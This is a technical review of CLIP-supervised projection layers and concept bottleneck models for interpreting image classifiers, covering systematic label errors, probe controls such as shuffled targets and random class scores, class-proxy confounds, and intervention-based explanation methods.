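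One paper proposes detecting systematic errors by measuring the average size of the label errors and their correlation with each backbone feature. Errors are harmful when both are large. On Elements and the first 50 human-labelled attributes of CUB, the errors of CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO all had many significant correlations with the features, far more than random errors did. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the paper reports only task accuracy, compared with that of random projections.

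Both measures need correct labels, so they cannot check a model that was built because no labels exist. Correlation alone is also a poor way to choose a source of labels. The average correlation was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore preferred Grounding DINO on this criterion, but its concepts were by far the worst under the correct rule.

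A third measure, the cosine between the learned weights and those learned from correct labels, fails differently because it can be near 0 even when nearly all the predictions are right. It was at most 0.05 for every model in the table, including the one that got 98% of the concepts right. If two features always have the same value, the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) give identical scores although their cosine is 0. Similarly, when many features overlap, very different weights can give nearly the same scores.

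### Repair with a few hundred labelled images

If CLIP's errors are systematic, more images from CLIP won't remove them, but a small number of human labels might. *Concepts Worth Having* tests this with 340 labelled images per dataset. Its method, VH-CBM, places every image in the embedding space of CLIP or DINOv3 and fits a Gaussian process for each concept. This is a statistical model that predicts a new image's label from nearby labelled images. The influence of one image on another falls with their distance r in proportion to

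exp(−r² / 2ρ²)

where ρ is a learned length. At a distance of ρ the factor is 0.61, and at 3ρ it is 0.01. An image far from all labelled examples gets an uncertain prediction, and the method uses this uncertainty to choose which concepts people should label next.

The table gives concept AUCs on the usual scale. Derma is a set of skin-lesion images whose seven concepts are types of lesion.

| Dataset | Share of images labelled | LF-CBM | VLG-CBM | Standard model, 340 labelled images | VH-CBM with CLIP | VH-CBM with DINOv3 | Standard model, all images labelled |
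|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 0.71% | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| CelebA | 1.4% | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Derma | 4.8% | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| CUB | 7.0% | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

Much of the improvement comes from the labels. A standard concept bottleneck model trained on 340 labelled images beats LF-CBM on all four datasets, and on CelebA it almost matches VH-CBM. The Gaussian process has a clearer effect on calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. VH-CBM's calibration error is between 0.02 and 0.04, compared with 0.14 to 0.40 for LF-CBM.

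The results also help show where CLIP's mistakes arise. VH-CBM predicts concepts from CLIP's image vectors much more accurately than CLIP does by comparing those vectors with text, so the vectors must contain information about the concepts that the comparison misses.

VH-CBM has to run CLIP or DINOv3 on every new image, so it does not correct a projection layer on a separate backbone. A linear map might do nearly as well as VH-CBM's Gaussian process. On CelebA and Derma, a linear classifier trained on the same DINOv3 embeddings matched or beat it. A linear map should also work on a ResNet-50's features if it is trained on human labels instead of CLIP's scores, but Debole and colleagues did not test this.

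Long concept lists are a bigger obstacle. Labelling 340 images for all 4,505 concepts in LF-CBM's ImageNet model would take about 1.5 million judgements. A concept found in only one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would also be missing from most random samples of 340 images. VH-CBM selects which concepts to label but not which images, so it would not solve that sampling problem.

Labels borrowed from another dataset take less work to obtain but are riskier. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained a concept layer on correctly labelled abstract patterns. It was 98% accurate on new patterns but 77% accurate on the Elements task images, where applying the correct rule to its predictions classified only 21% of objects correctly. To estimate this risk without concept labels for the task images, they trained a linear classifier to distinguish the two image sets by their backbone features. Its error rate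 ε gives a divergence of about 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 if the classifier does no better than chance and 2 if it makes no errors. Across pairs of image sets in Elements, the divergence had a correlation above 0.9 with the loss of concept accuracy.

### Replacing CLIP with a better teacher

Defenders of these methods can reply that the errors come from CLIP. The projection layer can be trained on targets from any model, so a better model could improve the scores without any other change. Oikarinen and colleagues say that LF-CBM works best where CLIP performs well, and for specialised fields such as medicine they recommend methods that use human labels.

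The tests so far partly support the reply. Debole and colleagues compared the labels from three possible teachers with the experts' labels. Each cell below gives precision, then recall.

| Teacher | Shapes3D | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 (a small model that answers questions about images) | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

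No teacher is best on all three datasets. The researchers had to turn CLIP's output into yes/no labels with a logistic regression for each concept, so the results in its row also depend on that regression.

Good labels do make the concept layer more accurate. On CUB, where Grounding DINO's labels are excellent, VLG-CBM's concept AUC in the first study was 0.79, compared with 0.25 for LF-CBM. However, VLG-CBM also uses a different loss, so the change of teacher may not explain the whole gap. Replacing CLIP with DINOv3 as LF-CBM's teacher on Elements tests that change more closely. Concept accuracy rose only from 56% to 58%, but accuracy under the correct rule rose from 54% to 78%.

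A more capable teacher can also introduce new errors. The prompt for LLaVA-Phi3 included the image's class before the question about each concept. In CelebA the class is the person's gender, so the model could answer a question about a moustache from the prompt alone. The concept bottleneck model trained on those answers had a leakage of 0.99, the highest in the study. Leaving the class out of the prompt would be an easy fix.

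These experiments did not include the strongest current vision-language models, which may label concepts much more accurately. Debole and colleagues left larger models out because of their cost, which grows quickly when a model has to answer a separate question for every image and concept. Even with perfect labels from the teacher, the mapping could still make errors. If a backbone's features do not distinguish a visible red head from a hidden one, no linear map from those features can reproduce correct labels for that concept.

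## Whether the scores show what the backbone contains or what CLIP believes

A predicted score can match the photograph and still reveal little about the backbone. This matters because people often fit these maps in order to study a particular network. Canizales and colleagues, for example, use CLIP as a "semantic lens" on what a separate vision model has learned. They map the model's features into CLIP's space and measure concepts there, and one of their explanations for images correctly classified as ships is "harbour". Treating this as a fact about the model takes an argument with four steps:

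1. The map is linear, so it adds little of its own.
2. It predicts CLIP's scores for the concept on new images.
3. The concept is therefore linearly decodable from the backbone's features.
4. The score therefore reports the backbone's own concept.

Moayeri and colleagues make the opening claim when they write that alignment with an affine map "minimally changes the content" of the representation.

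### How much a linear map can add

A probe is a small model that predicts some property from a network's internal activations. Projection layers and aligners are probes whose targets come from CLIP. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that an expressive enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from features that have lost no information about the input.

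A linear probe is more limited, but it can still memorise. Hewitt and Liang tested this on ELMo, a language model, with probes that predict a word's part of speech. They also trained probes on a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary gets one of 45 tags at random and keeps it wherever it appears. Because the tags are random, a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and remembering its tag. The linear probe got 97.2% of the real parts of speech right, but also 71.2% of the random tags. A probe with one hidden layer got 97.3% and 92.8%.

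In image networks, classes can take the place of words. Suppose we give each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes a random number and use it as the target for every photograph of that class. In the ideal case, a backbone trained on ImageNet gives all photographs of a class the same feature vector. With 2,048 features, the 1,000 class vectors can be linearly independent, and if they are, a linear map can send them to any 1,000 values. The map would then predict the random numbers perfectly, even on new photographs.

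When the backbone's features separate the classes well, a linear map can add a good deal of information they don't contain, because its weights can store an arbitrary score for each class. CLIP's average scores for "a red head" in each class aren't random, but the map could reproduce them in the same way.

### The part of a CLIP score that the features can reach

Let p(x) be CLIP's score for one concept. Least squares splits it into two parts:

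p(x) = ℓ(x) + r(x)

Here ℓ(x) = w · f(x) + b is the best linear prediction from the backbone's features, and the remainder r(x) is uncorrelated with every feature. The variances of the two parts add up to the variance of p, so

R² = Var(ℓ) / Var(p)

is the share of the variation in CLIP's scores that the backbone's features can reach. It can be as low as about 0.36 for a neuron that only just passes LF-CBM's filter.

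The concept's name and the target p both come from CLIP. The backbone only limits how much of the target a linear map can reproduce, and the part it reproduces can include mistakes. If CLIP's score is the correct score c plus an error e, then

ℓ_p = ℓ_c + ℓ_e

because the least-squares prediction of a sum is the sum of the predictions. The map outputs the decodable part of the truth plus the decodable part of CLIP's error, which is why systematic errors pass into the map.

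An invented example shows how misleading R² can be. Suppose CLIP's score for "a red head" is

p = 0.7s + 0.3h + r

where s measures how much the bird looks like a red-headed species, h measures whether a red head is visible, and r covers everything else. To keep the arithmetic simple, s, h and p each have a variance of 1, and s, h and r are uncorrelated. The last column estimates the cosine-cubed similarity from the correlation, assuming normally distributed scores.

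| What the backbone encodes | R² | Correlation with CLIP | Cosine-cubed similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species only | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Visible head colour only | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Both | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

The backbone that encodes only the visible head colour has by far the worst fit. With a cut-off of 0.45, LF-CBM would delete its neuron and keep the one that tracks only the species.

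Predicting CLIP's scores is thus neither sufficient nor necessary for the concept to be linearly decodable. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting whether a language model has seen a benchmark's questions in training, summarises the usual view that a failed probe shows only that a property isn't linearly decodable at the layer tested. When the probe is trained to predict CLIP's scores, a poor fit doesn't show even that. Head colour, for example, is perfectly decodable from the second backbone in the table, and a probe trained on correct labels would find it.

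A concept can be decodable from the backbone's features even if the backbone doesn't use it. Every weighted sum of the 2,048 features is linearly decodable, including the outputs of a random projection layer. Fitting the mapping to CLIP's scores for a concept selects one of these sums and labels it with the concept's name. Showing that the backbone uses the concept would require evidence that the network's later computations depend on that sum.

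### When the class stands in for the concept

The species-only backbone is one case of a more general problem. CLIP's scores for a concept vary between classes and between photographs of the same class. If most of the variation is between classes, a mapping can predict the scores well from features that encode only the class. The following scores are invented.

| Photograph | CLIP's score for "a red head" | Best prediction from the class alone |
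|---|---|---|
| Woodpecker, head visible | 3 | 2 |
| Woodpecker, head turned away | 1 | 2 |
| Gull in front of a red boat | −1 | −2 |
| Gull over open sea | −3 | −2 |

CLIP's scores have a variance of 5, and the class averages, 2 and −2, have a variance of 4, so 80% of the variance lies between classes. If a backbone encodes only "woodpecker" or "gull", a mapping from its features can reach R² = 0.8 and a correlation of √0.8 = 0.89, although the features contain no information about heads. The mapping gives the two woodpeckers the same score, though only one shows its head.

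The remedy is to measure the fit within classes. If B is the share of variance between classes, then

R² = B · R²_between + (1 − B) · R²_within

R²_between measures how well the map predicts CLIP's class averages, and R²_within measures how well it predicts each photograph's difference from its class average. In the example, R²_between is 1 and R²_within is 0. With B = 0.8, an overall R² of 0.6 could mean that the map predicts class averages fairly well and none of the variation within classes (R²_between = 0.75, R²_within = 0), or that it predicts class averages less well and all of the variation within classes (R²_between = 0.5, R²_within = 1).

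This calculation tests an already fitted map, which may fail to capture within-class differences because they contributed little to its loss. To find out what information is available in the backbone's features, we would instead subtract the class averages from both the features and CLIP's scores and fit a new map to the differences.

Moayeri and colleagues provide some visual evidence that aligned features follow such differences. They sorted the photographs within a class by their similarity to a phrase. The American lobster class had the highest average similarity to "red food", and its lowest-scoring photographs showed uncooked lobsters. Class identity can't explain an ordering within one class. However, the evidence is a few selected images, and cooked and uncooked lobsters differ in overall colour, which is probably easier to detect than the colour of a bird's head.

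A good fit within classes would still need checking against the photographs. CLIP's scores for bird parts hardly depend on whether the part is visible, so they may vary within a species for other reasons, such as pose or distance. A map could reproduce those differences even if they have nothing to do with the named part. A small set of labelled photographs from the same class would show whether the score rises when the part is visible.

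Another test is to leave whole classes out when fitting the map. A table of random class scores can't help predict the scores of a class that isn't in it. Hewitt and Liang's random tags work the same way, since a probe can only guess the tag of a word that wasn't in its training data. If a map fitted to 800 ImageNet classes also predicts CLIP's scores for the other 200, it must use something the classes have in common.

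That something could still be a broad category. A map fitted to several woodpecker species may give a new woodpecker a high score for "a red head" just because it looks like a woodpecker. Leaving out all woodpeckers when fitting the map would make the test stricter. Testing on classes that the backbone never saw in training would also be better, because ImageNet training has already taught it to separate all 1,000 of its classes.

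No published study appears to report how well maps to CLIP's concept scores fit within classes or on held-out classes. The closest result comes from an aligner that Moayeri and colleagues trained on a third of the ImageNet classes, but its target was SimCLR rather than CLIP, and they measured classification accuracy.

In another experiment, they took the weights that three ImageNet models use for each class, mapped them into CLIP's space and had a text generator produce one word for each. Human raters found the words relevant to the class in 92% to 95% of cases. This result is impressive but cannot rule out class proxies, because a map that had learned only which class is which could also achieve it.

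### Two limiting cases

Suppose the backbone is the same CLIP image encoder that supplies the targets, and its output vectors v have length 1. CLIP's score for a phrase with text vector t is then v · t, which is a linear function of v. The best weights are therefore t, and R² is 1 for every phrase whose scores vary, including "loud music" and a string of random letters. A perfect fit here shows only that the backbone and the teacher are the same network.

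The two CIFAR models of Oikarinen and colleagues come close to this case, because their backbone is CLIP's ResNet-50 image encoder. The fit will be imperfect if the targets come from a different version of CLIP.

In the opposite case, the backbone has random weights, but its features still depend on the image's colours, brightness and coarse patterns. A linear map might predict some of CLIP's variation for "a snowy field" from the amount of white in the picture. An R² above zero is therefore no evidence that the backbone learned anything in training. The relevant measure is the gap in R² between the trained network and an untrained copy.

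No published study appears to have fitted a mapping from an untrained network's features to CLIP's concept scores. In the nearest comparison, *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) trained a linear layer to turn an image encoder's output into input for GPT-J, a text-only language model with 6 billion parameters. Both networks stayed frozen while the layer was trained on captioned images. The table shows how often the resulting caption named the animal in a photograph, and how closely captions of everyday photographs matched human ones on a standard score (higher is better).

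| Image encoder | What it was trained on | Correct animal | Caption score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NF-ResNet-50 | Nothing (random weights) | 0.4% | 4.8 |
| BEIT | Images without labels | 13% | 22.3 |
| NF-ResNet-50 | ImageNet classes | 43% | 36.2 |
| CLIP | Images with captions | 59% | 54.9 |

The two NF-ResNet-50 rows differ only in the network's training, so the map and the language model can't account for the gap between 0.4% and 43%. When BEIT's captions named the wrong animal, it was usually a close relative of the right one, so BEIT's low figure doesn't mean that its features contain little information. After training on image classes, BEIT's caption score rose from 22.3 to 51.0.

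The same study shows how much of a result can come from the target model. Given four examples, GPT-J correctly answered 36.99% of questions about images without seeing any image. Accuracy was 37.43% with the untrained encoder connected and 39.17% with the trained NF-ResNet-50. Someone who saw only the last figure might credit the image encoder with knowledge that came almost entirely from the language model.

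Merullo and colleagues also warn that a language model that detects a beach may generate "building a sandcastle" because the words often occur together. CLIP's text vectors could have a similar effect. If the vectors for "a beach" and "a sandcastle" are close, a backbone that detects only beaches will produce a high score for both.

### Shuffled targets and random class scores

Researchers who use probes have standard controls for separating what a network contains from what the probe or the target contributes. The random projection baseline isn't one of these controls, because it tests task accuracy and doesn't show why a trained map fits CLIP's scores.

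The simplest control shuffles the targets between examples and trains the probe again. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), which probes language models for geographical knowledge, repeats this ten times and computes

error reduction = 1 − (error on the real targets) / (error on the shuffled targets)

This measure suits CLIP's scores because it works for continuous targets. With squared error, it equals R² if the shuffled probe can do no better on new images than predict the average.

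*Refit the Probe* (2026), a more recent example, shows what a clean result looks like. On a task where guessing gives 50% accuracy, probes trained on the real labels were at least 99.97% accurate, while probes trained on shuffled labels averaged between 49.8% and 50.2%.

Shuffling CLIP's scores between all images would probably give an equally clean result on ImageNet, but it would only rule out overfitting. With d features and n training images, a least-squares fit to shuffled scores has an average R² of d/(n − 1) on the images used for fitting. This average is 0.16% for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and 8.7% for a ResNet-18, which has 512 features, on CUB's 5,900 training images. The higher value is a good reason to measure the fit on new images for CUB.

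Full shuffling also destroys the differences between classes, so it can't detect a class proxy. Shuffling scores only within each class would be more useful. In the woodpecker and gull example, this might swap the scores of 3 and 1, but the class averages would stay at 2 and −2. A backbone that encodes only the class would still reach R² = 0.8 after refitting. If the original R² had been 0.95, the drop to 0.8 would show that the map had been predicting differences within the classes.

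Random class scores, the image version of Hewitt and Liang's control task, test the opposite possibility. They keep the class structure but remove any connection with the concept. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task, and they show that two representations can rank differently on selectivity than on accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 points against 31.4). Part of the first layer's advantage in accuracy may come from making individual words easier to identify. Similarly, one backbone might fit CLIP's scores better than another only because it separates the classes better.

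A high control score depends on the network's features as well as on the probe's ability to memorise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) repeated a control task on a language model with random weights and found that accuracy dropped substantially. For a map to CLIP, a high score on random classes would therefore show that the backbone makes class identity easy to read, as the class-proxy explanation requires.

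The published work on CLIP-supervised projections seems to include neither shuffled targets nor random class scores as controls. Each would take only another linear fit to the saved features, because the images have already gone through both networks.

### Changing the backbone while CLIP stays the same

The scores depend partly on the backbone. If they came entirely from CLIP, every backbone would give roughly the same results with the same teacher, but in zero-shot tests by Moayeri and colleagues, one ResNet recognised handwritten digits about twice as well as the other backbones.

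The other backbones' features may still contain information about digits. The aligner was trained on ImageNet photographs, where digits are rare, so training did little to make it use features that distinguish a 3 from an 8. Fitting a new linear map to digit images would show whether the limit lies in the backbone or the aligner.

*Zoom-shot* (2024), which maps several vision encoders to one CLIP model, reports that DINOv2, after mapping, classified CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images more accurately than CLIP. A map that copies CLIP's scores imperfectly can be more accurate than CLIP if what it fails to copy is mostly error. Suppose the correct score and CLIP's error each have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated. CLIP's score then has a correlation of 0.71 with the correct score. If the backbone encodes the correct score and nothing related to the error, the map's output has a correlation of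 1 with the correct score. The advantage must come from the backbone's features, although CLIP supplied the targets.

Backbones also differ in comparisons on human-labelled concepts. In *LG-CAV*, Huang, Song and colleagues (2024) trained a direction for each concept in the feature space of several ImageNet networks. They trained each direction on CLIP's scores for 1,000 images, together with ten labelled images that show the concept and ten that don't. They tested the directions on other images from Broden, half of which showed the concept, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

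| Backbone | 20 labelled images only | Labelled images and CLIP's scores | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 68.9% | 77.5% | 8.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 71.3% | 76.5% | 5.1 |
| DenseNet-121 | 72.5% | 79.1% | 6.6 |
| VGG-13 | 67.4% | 70.7% | 3.3 |
| ViT-B | 65.4% | 70.5% | 5.2 |

With the same teacher, accuracy ranges from 70.5% to 79.1%. Backbones that do well with labels alone also tend to do well with CLIP's help, with a correlation of 0.85 between the two accuracies across these five networks and three others in the study. This suggests that the features limit what a concept direction can achieve, whatever the source of the targets. However, both columns use the same 20 labelled images, which probably accounts for some of the correlation. Training only on CLIP's scores would be a cleaner test.

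The benefit of CLIP's scores also depended on how the loss used them. The first version of the method used a loss that compared raw cosines from the two networks, and it gave lower accuracy than training on the labelled images alone. Putting CLIP's scores on the same scale as the backbone's raised accuracy by an average of 5.8 points. Backbone comparisons therefore need a loss that doesn't favour networks whose similarities have the same range as CLIP's.

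### Changing the teacher while the backbone stays the same

This control tests the claim that a score reports the backbone's own concept. If the claim is true, replacing CLIP with another competent teacher should make little difference, because the features haven't changed.

In the synthetic-image experiment of Schmalwasser and colleagues, switching the teacher from CLIP to DINOv3 raised accuracy under the correct rule by 24 points. The outputs named after shapes and colours therefore depended on the teacher as well as the network. Concept accuracy hardly changed, though, so some of the difference may come from where the outputs cross the threshold for "present" rather than from what they respond to.

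Huang and colleagues also vary the vision-language model in an ablation, but accuracy alone can't show whether two teachers lead to the same concept direction, since two equally accurate maps can make different mistakes. A more direct test would measure the correlation between the two maps' outputs on new images and compare it with the correlation between the teachers' own scores. No published study of these projections appears to report this comparison.

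Suppose two maps are trained on teachers whose scores are c + e₁ and c + e₂, where the truth c and the two errors are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The teachers' scores then have a correlation of 0.5. If the backbone encodes only c, both maps output c and their correlation is 1. If it encodes c and both errors, the maps reproduce the teachers' scores exactly and the correlation stays at 0.5. If it encodes only the errors, the correlation is 0. If the maps' outputs were more strongly correlated than the teachers' scores, that would be good evidence that the backbone's features filter out errors the teachers don't share.

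The evidence would be weaker if the teachers made the same mistakes. Two versions of CLIP trained on web captions may both associate woodpeckers with red heads, and their maps would then both give a high "red head" score to a woodpecker whose head is out of view. Comparing CLIP with a few hundred human labels would avoid this problem, as long as the labels record what is visible in each photograph rather than what is typical of the species.

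## Whether the backbone uses the concepts it is credited with

Even if a linear map can predict head colour from a backbone's features, the original classifier may not use that information. To find out, we have to change head colour in the features and see whether the class score changes.

For features from the last hidden stage, the original score for a class is w · f(x) + b, so changing the features by Δ changes the score by w · Δ. Finding Δ is harder, because the weights used to predict a concept from the features don't show how the features change with the concept. Suppose a backbone has two features, where the first is head colour plus brightness and the second is brightness alone. The weights (1, −1) recover head colour, but repainting the head changes only the first feature, so Δ is (1, 0). If the classifier's weights are (1, 1), using (1, −1) as Δ would give an effect of 0, when repainting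 the head actually changes the score by 1.

### What the "a hat" intervention proves

An LF-CBM can't show whether the original classifier uses the concepts, because Oikarinen and colleagues replace that classifier's last layer with one trained on the concept scores and the true class labels. The concept contributions explain the new model's predictions exactly, but not the original's. On ImageNet the new model is 4.2 points less accurate, so their predictions must differ on at least about 2,100 of the 50,000 validation images. For the Places365 model, there are no original scene predictions to explain, because its ResNet-50 backbone predicted ImageNet categories.

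In the strainer example, reducing the score for "a hat" from 2.70 to 0 changed the new model's prediction because it lowered the lead of "poke bonnet" over "strainer" by 2.70 times the difference between the two classes' weights for "a hat". The largest weights in the model are usually between 0.5 and 1. If "a hat" has a weight in that range for "poke bonnet" and a weight of 0 for "strainer", the lead fell by 1.35 to 2.70.

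The original ResNet-50 may have recognised the strainer correctly. If it also predicted "poke bonnet", the cause may have been the object's rounded shape or a person nearby, regardless of what the "a hat" output measures. The edit also does not correspond to any change in the photograph. The model computes 4,505 scores from 2,048 features, so generally no feature vector lowers one score by 2.70 and leaves the other 4,504 unchanged.

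To test the original classifier, we would have to change the features so that the "a hat" output falls by 2.70, then apply the classifier's last layer to the changed features. Infinitely many feature changes lower the output by that amount, and they can have different effects on the original prediction.

Oikarinen and colleagues also edited the new model's weights. The model had misclassified a grasshopper as a cricket, so they raised the weight of "a green color" for grasshoppers and lowered it for crickets. Five such edits changed ten weights, corrected 38 validation predictions and made 17 correct ones wrong. Editing weights this way is useful for controlling a model that someone intends to deploy, but it gives no information about the classifier that model replaced.

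### Turning class weights into words

Moayeri and colleagues do start from the original classifier when they decode class weights into words. They generate the words with ZeroCap, a captioning method that uses a CLIP vector to guide the language model GPT-2. Crowdworkers judged each word against a collage of photographs from the class and accepted 95.14% of the words for a ResNet-50, 94.48% for a Swin transformer and 92.18% for a vision transformer trained without labels.

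A class's weight vector is easy to match to the class name because training tends to turn the vector towards the features of that class's images, and the aligner learned where CLIP places those same images. A single general word is also enough to satisfy the raters. For example, "dog" is relevant to all of the more than 100 dog breeds in ImageNet.

Decoding a weight vector to its class name doesn't show what visual evidence a classifier uses. One classifier might recognise woodpeckers by their heads and another by tree trunks, and both weight vectors could decode to "woodpecker". A harder test would exclude class names and their synonyms, then check whether changing the decoded concept in a photograph changes the classifier's score.

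### TEXTER: selecting features before alignment

Aligning all of an image's features produces a description of the whole picture, including parts that don't affect the model's decision. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* gives the example of a cat among cushions, for which text-to-concept returned "cushions" and the paper's own method, TEXTER, returned "whisker spots".

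1. Rewrite the features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a vector using a few active units from a large set. The set is eight times as long as the feature vector, and 10% of the units stay active.
2. Score each unit's contribution to the predicted class with integrated gradients, which averages the unit's effect on the class score as all units grow from zero to their actual values. With a linear last layer, the result is simply the unit's value times its weight for the class.
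3. Take the six units with the highest contributions and generate a synthetic image that activates them strongly.
4. Pass six random crops of this image through the backbone and the affine aligner.
5. Compare the results with about 130 phrases and return the three closest. GPT-3.5 writes 100 of the phrases from the class name, and a vision-language model writes 30 from the photograph and the class name.

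The second step connects the explanation to the original decision, but the third weakens that connection because the synthetic image shows what excites the six units most, which may differ from what activated them in the photograph. For example, the ResNet-50 neuron that responds most to snow and more weakly to dog-like animals would produce a snowy image even when a dog had activated it. The autoencoder should reduce this problem by separating concepts that are mixed in a single neuron.

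As a check, the classifier labels the synthetic images. With the autoencoder, its top prediction matched the original one for 83% of images on a ResNet-50 and 99% on a vision transformer. Without the autoencoder, the match rates were 92% and 11%. The six units are therefore usually enough to produce the predicted class. But an image optimised directly for the class score would also pass this check without identifying any concept.

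The main comparison of explanations is partly circular because it scores phrases by their similarity to TEXTER's synthetic images, and TEXTER chooses phrases by nearly the same criterion. On a ResNet-50, TEXTER scored 0.227, against 0.207 for text-to-concept and 0.205 for random phrases. When the comparison used original ImageNet photographs instead, text-to-concept scored highest.

A perturbation test is more independent. A segmentation model finds the region of the photograph that matches each phrase. The insertion score measures how quickly the class score rises as the test adds these regions to a blank image, and the deletion score measures how much of the class score remains as the test removes them from the photograph. A high insertion score and a low deletion score are best. The photographs come from PASCAL VOC, where one picture often contains several kinds of object.

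| Backbone | Insertion: random phrases | Insertion: text-to-concept | Insertion: TEXTER | Deletion: random phrases | Deletion: text-to-concept | Deletion: TEXTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| ResNet-50 trained without labels | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Vision transformer | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
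| Vision transformer pretrained without labels | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.29 |

TEXTER wins every comparison, mostly by small margins. Some of its lead may come from describing the right object, because the phrase list covers every class the model predicts for the photograph and only TEXTER takes account of which class needs explaining. Random phrases from that class's own list would be a fairer baseline. The paper acknowledges that the test also can't distinguish between phrases that cover the same region, such as "cat body" and "striped pattern".

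### Erasing concepts and running the classifier again

Canizales and colleagues intervene on the original classifier's features. They map an image's features into CLIP's space and erase some concepts there. They then use a second linear map to return to the backbone's space and apply the classifier's last layer to see whether the prediction changes.

They look for two kinds of explanation. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that preserves the prediction when all others are erased. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose erasure changes the prediction. If a classifier predicts "ship" whenever it detects a harbour or the sea, then {harbour} and {sea} are both abductive explanations, and {harbour, sea} is the contrastive one. Every contrastive explanation shares at least one concept with every abductive explanation, because otherwise erasing it would leave intact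 a set of concepts sufficient for the prediction.

There are three erasure methods. The new one, Ortho, finds the smallest change to the image vector z that sets the dot products with the erased concepts to zero and keeps the others fixed:

r = z − C G⁺ (Cᵀz − t)

The columns of C are the concept vectors, t lists the desired dot products, G is CᵀC, and G⁺ is the pseudoinverse of G. SpLiCE instead approximates the image vector as a sum of a few concept vectors and drops the terms for the erased concepts. LEACE uses examples with and without a concept to find the smallest adjustment that prevents any linear classifier from detecting the concept.

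With 300 concepts there are 2³⁰⁰ possible sets, so an exhaustive search is impossible. One algorithm tries every set of up to two concepts. Another exploits the overlap between the two kinds of explanation:

1. Choose a smallest set that shares a concept with every contrastive explanation found so far and doesn't contain a known abductive explanation.
2. Erase everything outside this set.
3. If the prediction survives, remove concepts from the set one by one while it still survives. The result is an abductive explanation.
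4. If the prediction changes, the erased concepts are enough to change it. Shrink that set in the same way to get a contrastive explanation.
5. Repeat, up to 250 times.

A third algorithm takes the explanations found for individual images and tests them on the other images in the group, such as all correctly classified cars.

These searches assume that restoring an erased concept never turns the original prediction into a different one. Canizales and colleagues tested this by restoring up to ten random concepts to abductive explanations. The prediction stayed the same in 53% to 99% of tests, depending on the model and the group of images. Some of the "sufficient" sets are therefore sufficient only when almost all other concepts are erased. Canizales and colleagues also prove that the definition of a contrastive explanation doesn't need the assumption. But when the assumption fails, removing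 concepts one at a time can miss a smaller set.

For the four groups of images in the main results, at least one erasure method could cover every image with five or fewer explanations. That is convenient for an analyst, but each image has many explanations to choose from. For correctly classified cars on a ResNet-18, Ortho with the third algorithm found an average of 548 abductive and 1,602 contrastive explanations per image. An informative control would be to erase random directions with invented names. If that also changed predictions, and a few of the resulting explanations also covered the whole group, good coverage would be weak evidence that the backbone uses the named concepts.

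Some frequent explanations are implausible. One for ships combined "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea", and one for sea or lake images misclassified as forest combined "smoke", "rat" and "duck". The classifier may be using these odd combinations, or the directions named "sausage" and "rat" may represent something else. Canizales and colleagues suggest that VGG19's higher share of implausible explanations may come from its maps to and from CLIP rather than from the classifier's logic.

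### Matching the classifier's output instead of CLIP's scores

In *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis object that CLIP-supervised methods interpret a network through CLIP's measure of similarity and can transfer CLIP's biases to it. Their method instead learns from the original classifier's predictions.

1. Run the frozen classifier on the training images and keep its probability o_i for each class i.
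2. Encode "an image of a {class}" for every class name with a text-only sentence encoder.
3. Train a small network to map f(x) into the text encoder's space, so that a softmax over the mapped vector's cosines with the class names gives probabilities p_i close to o_i. The loss is −Σ_i o_i log p_i.
4. Score any concept by the cosine between its text vector and the mapped features.
5. Set each concept's weight for a class to the cosine between the concept's text vector and the class name's.

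The last step means that the final classifier needs no training. If C now has one row per concept and U one row per class name, the class scores for a mapped vector v are

v Cᵀ C Uᵀ

Before any concepts are used, the mapped ResNet-50 classifies 75.80% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 76.13% for the original. Across 40 networks, the average loss in accuracy is about 0.2 points. Similar accuracy doesn't guarantee the same predictions, and the probabilities may also differ. The formula applies a softmax to plain cosines, which with 1,000 classes can't give any class more than 0.73%, even if the right class has a cosine of 1 and all the others −1. Unless the training code multiplies the cosines by a constant, as CLIP does, the map can preserve the order of the classes but not a confident classifier's probabilities.

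With 20,000 common English words as concepts, the ResNet-50 model reaches 73.9% accuracy, and the best model, a ConvNeXtV2, reaches 86.4%. Sammani and colleagues point out that if CᵀC were the identity matrix, the concept layer would leave the class scores unchanged. This makes accuracy a poor test of the concepts. The text vectors have 384 entries, and for 20,000 random unit vectors of that length, CᵀC is close to 52 times the identity. Random concepts should therefore keep the ResNet-50's accuracy near 75.8%, above the 73.9% it reaches with real words.

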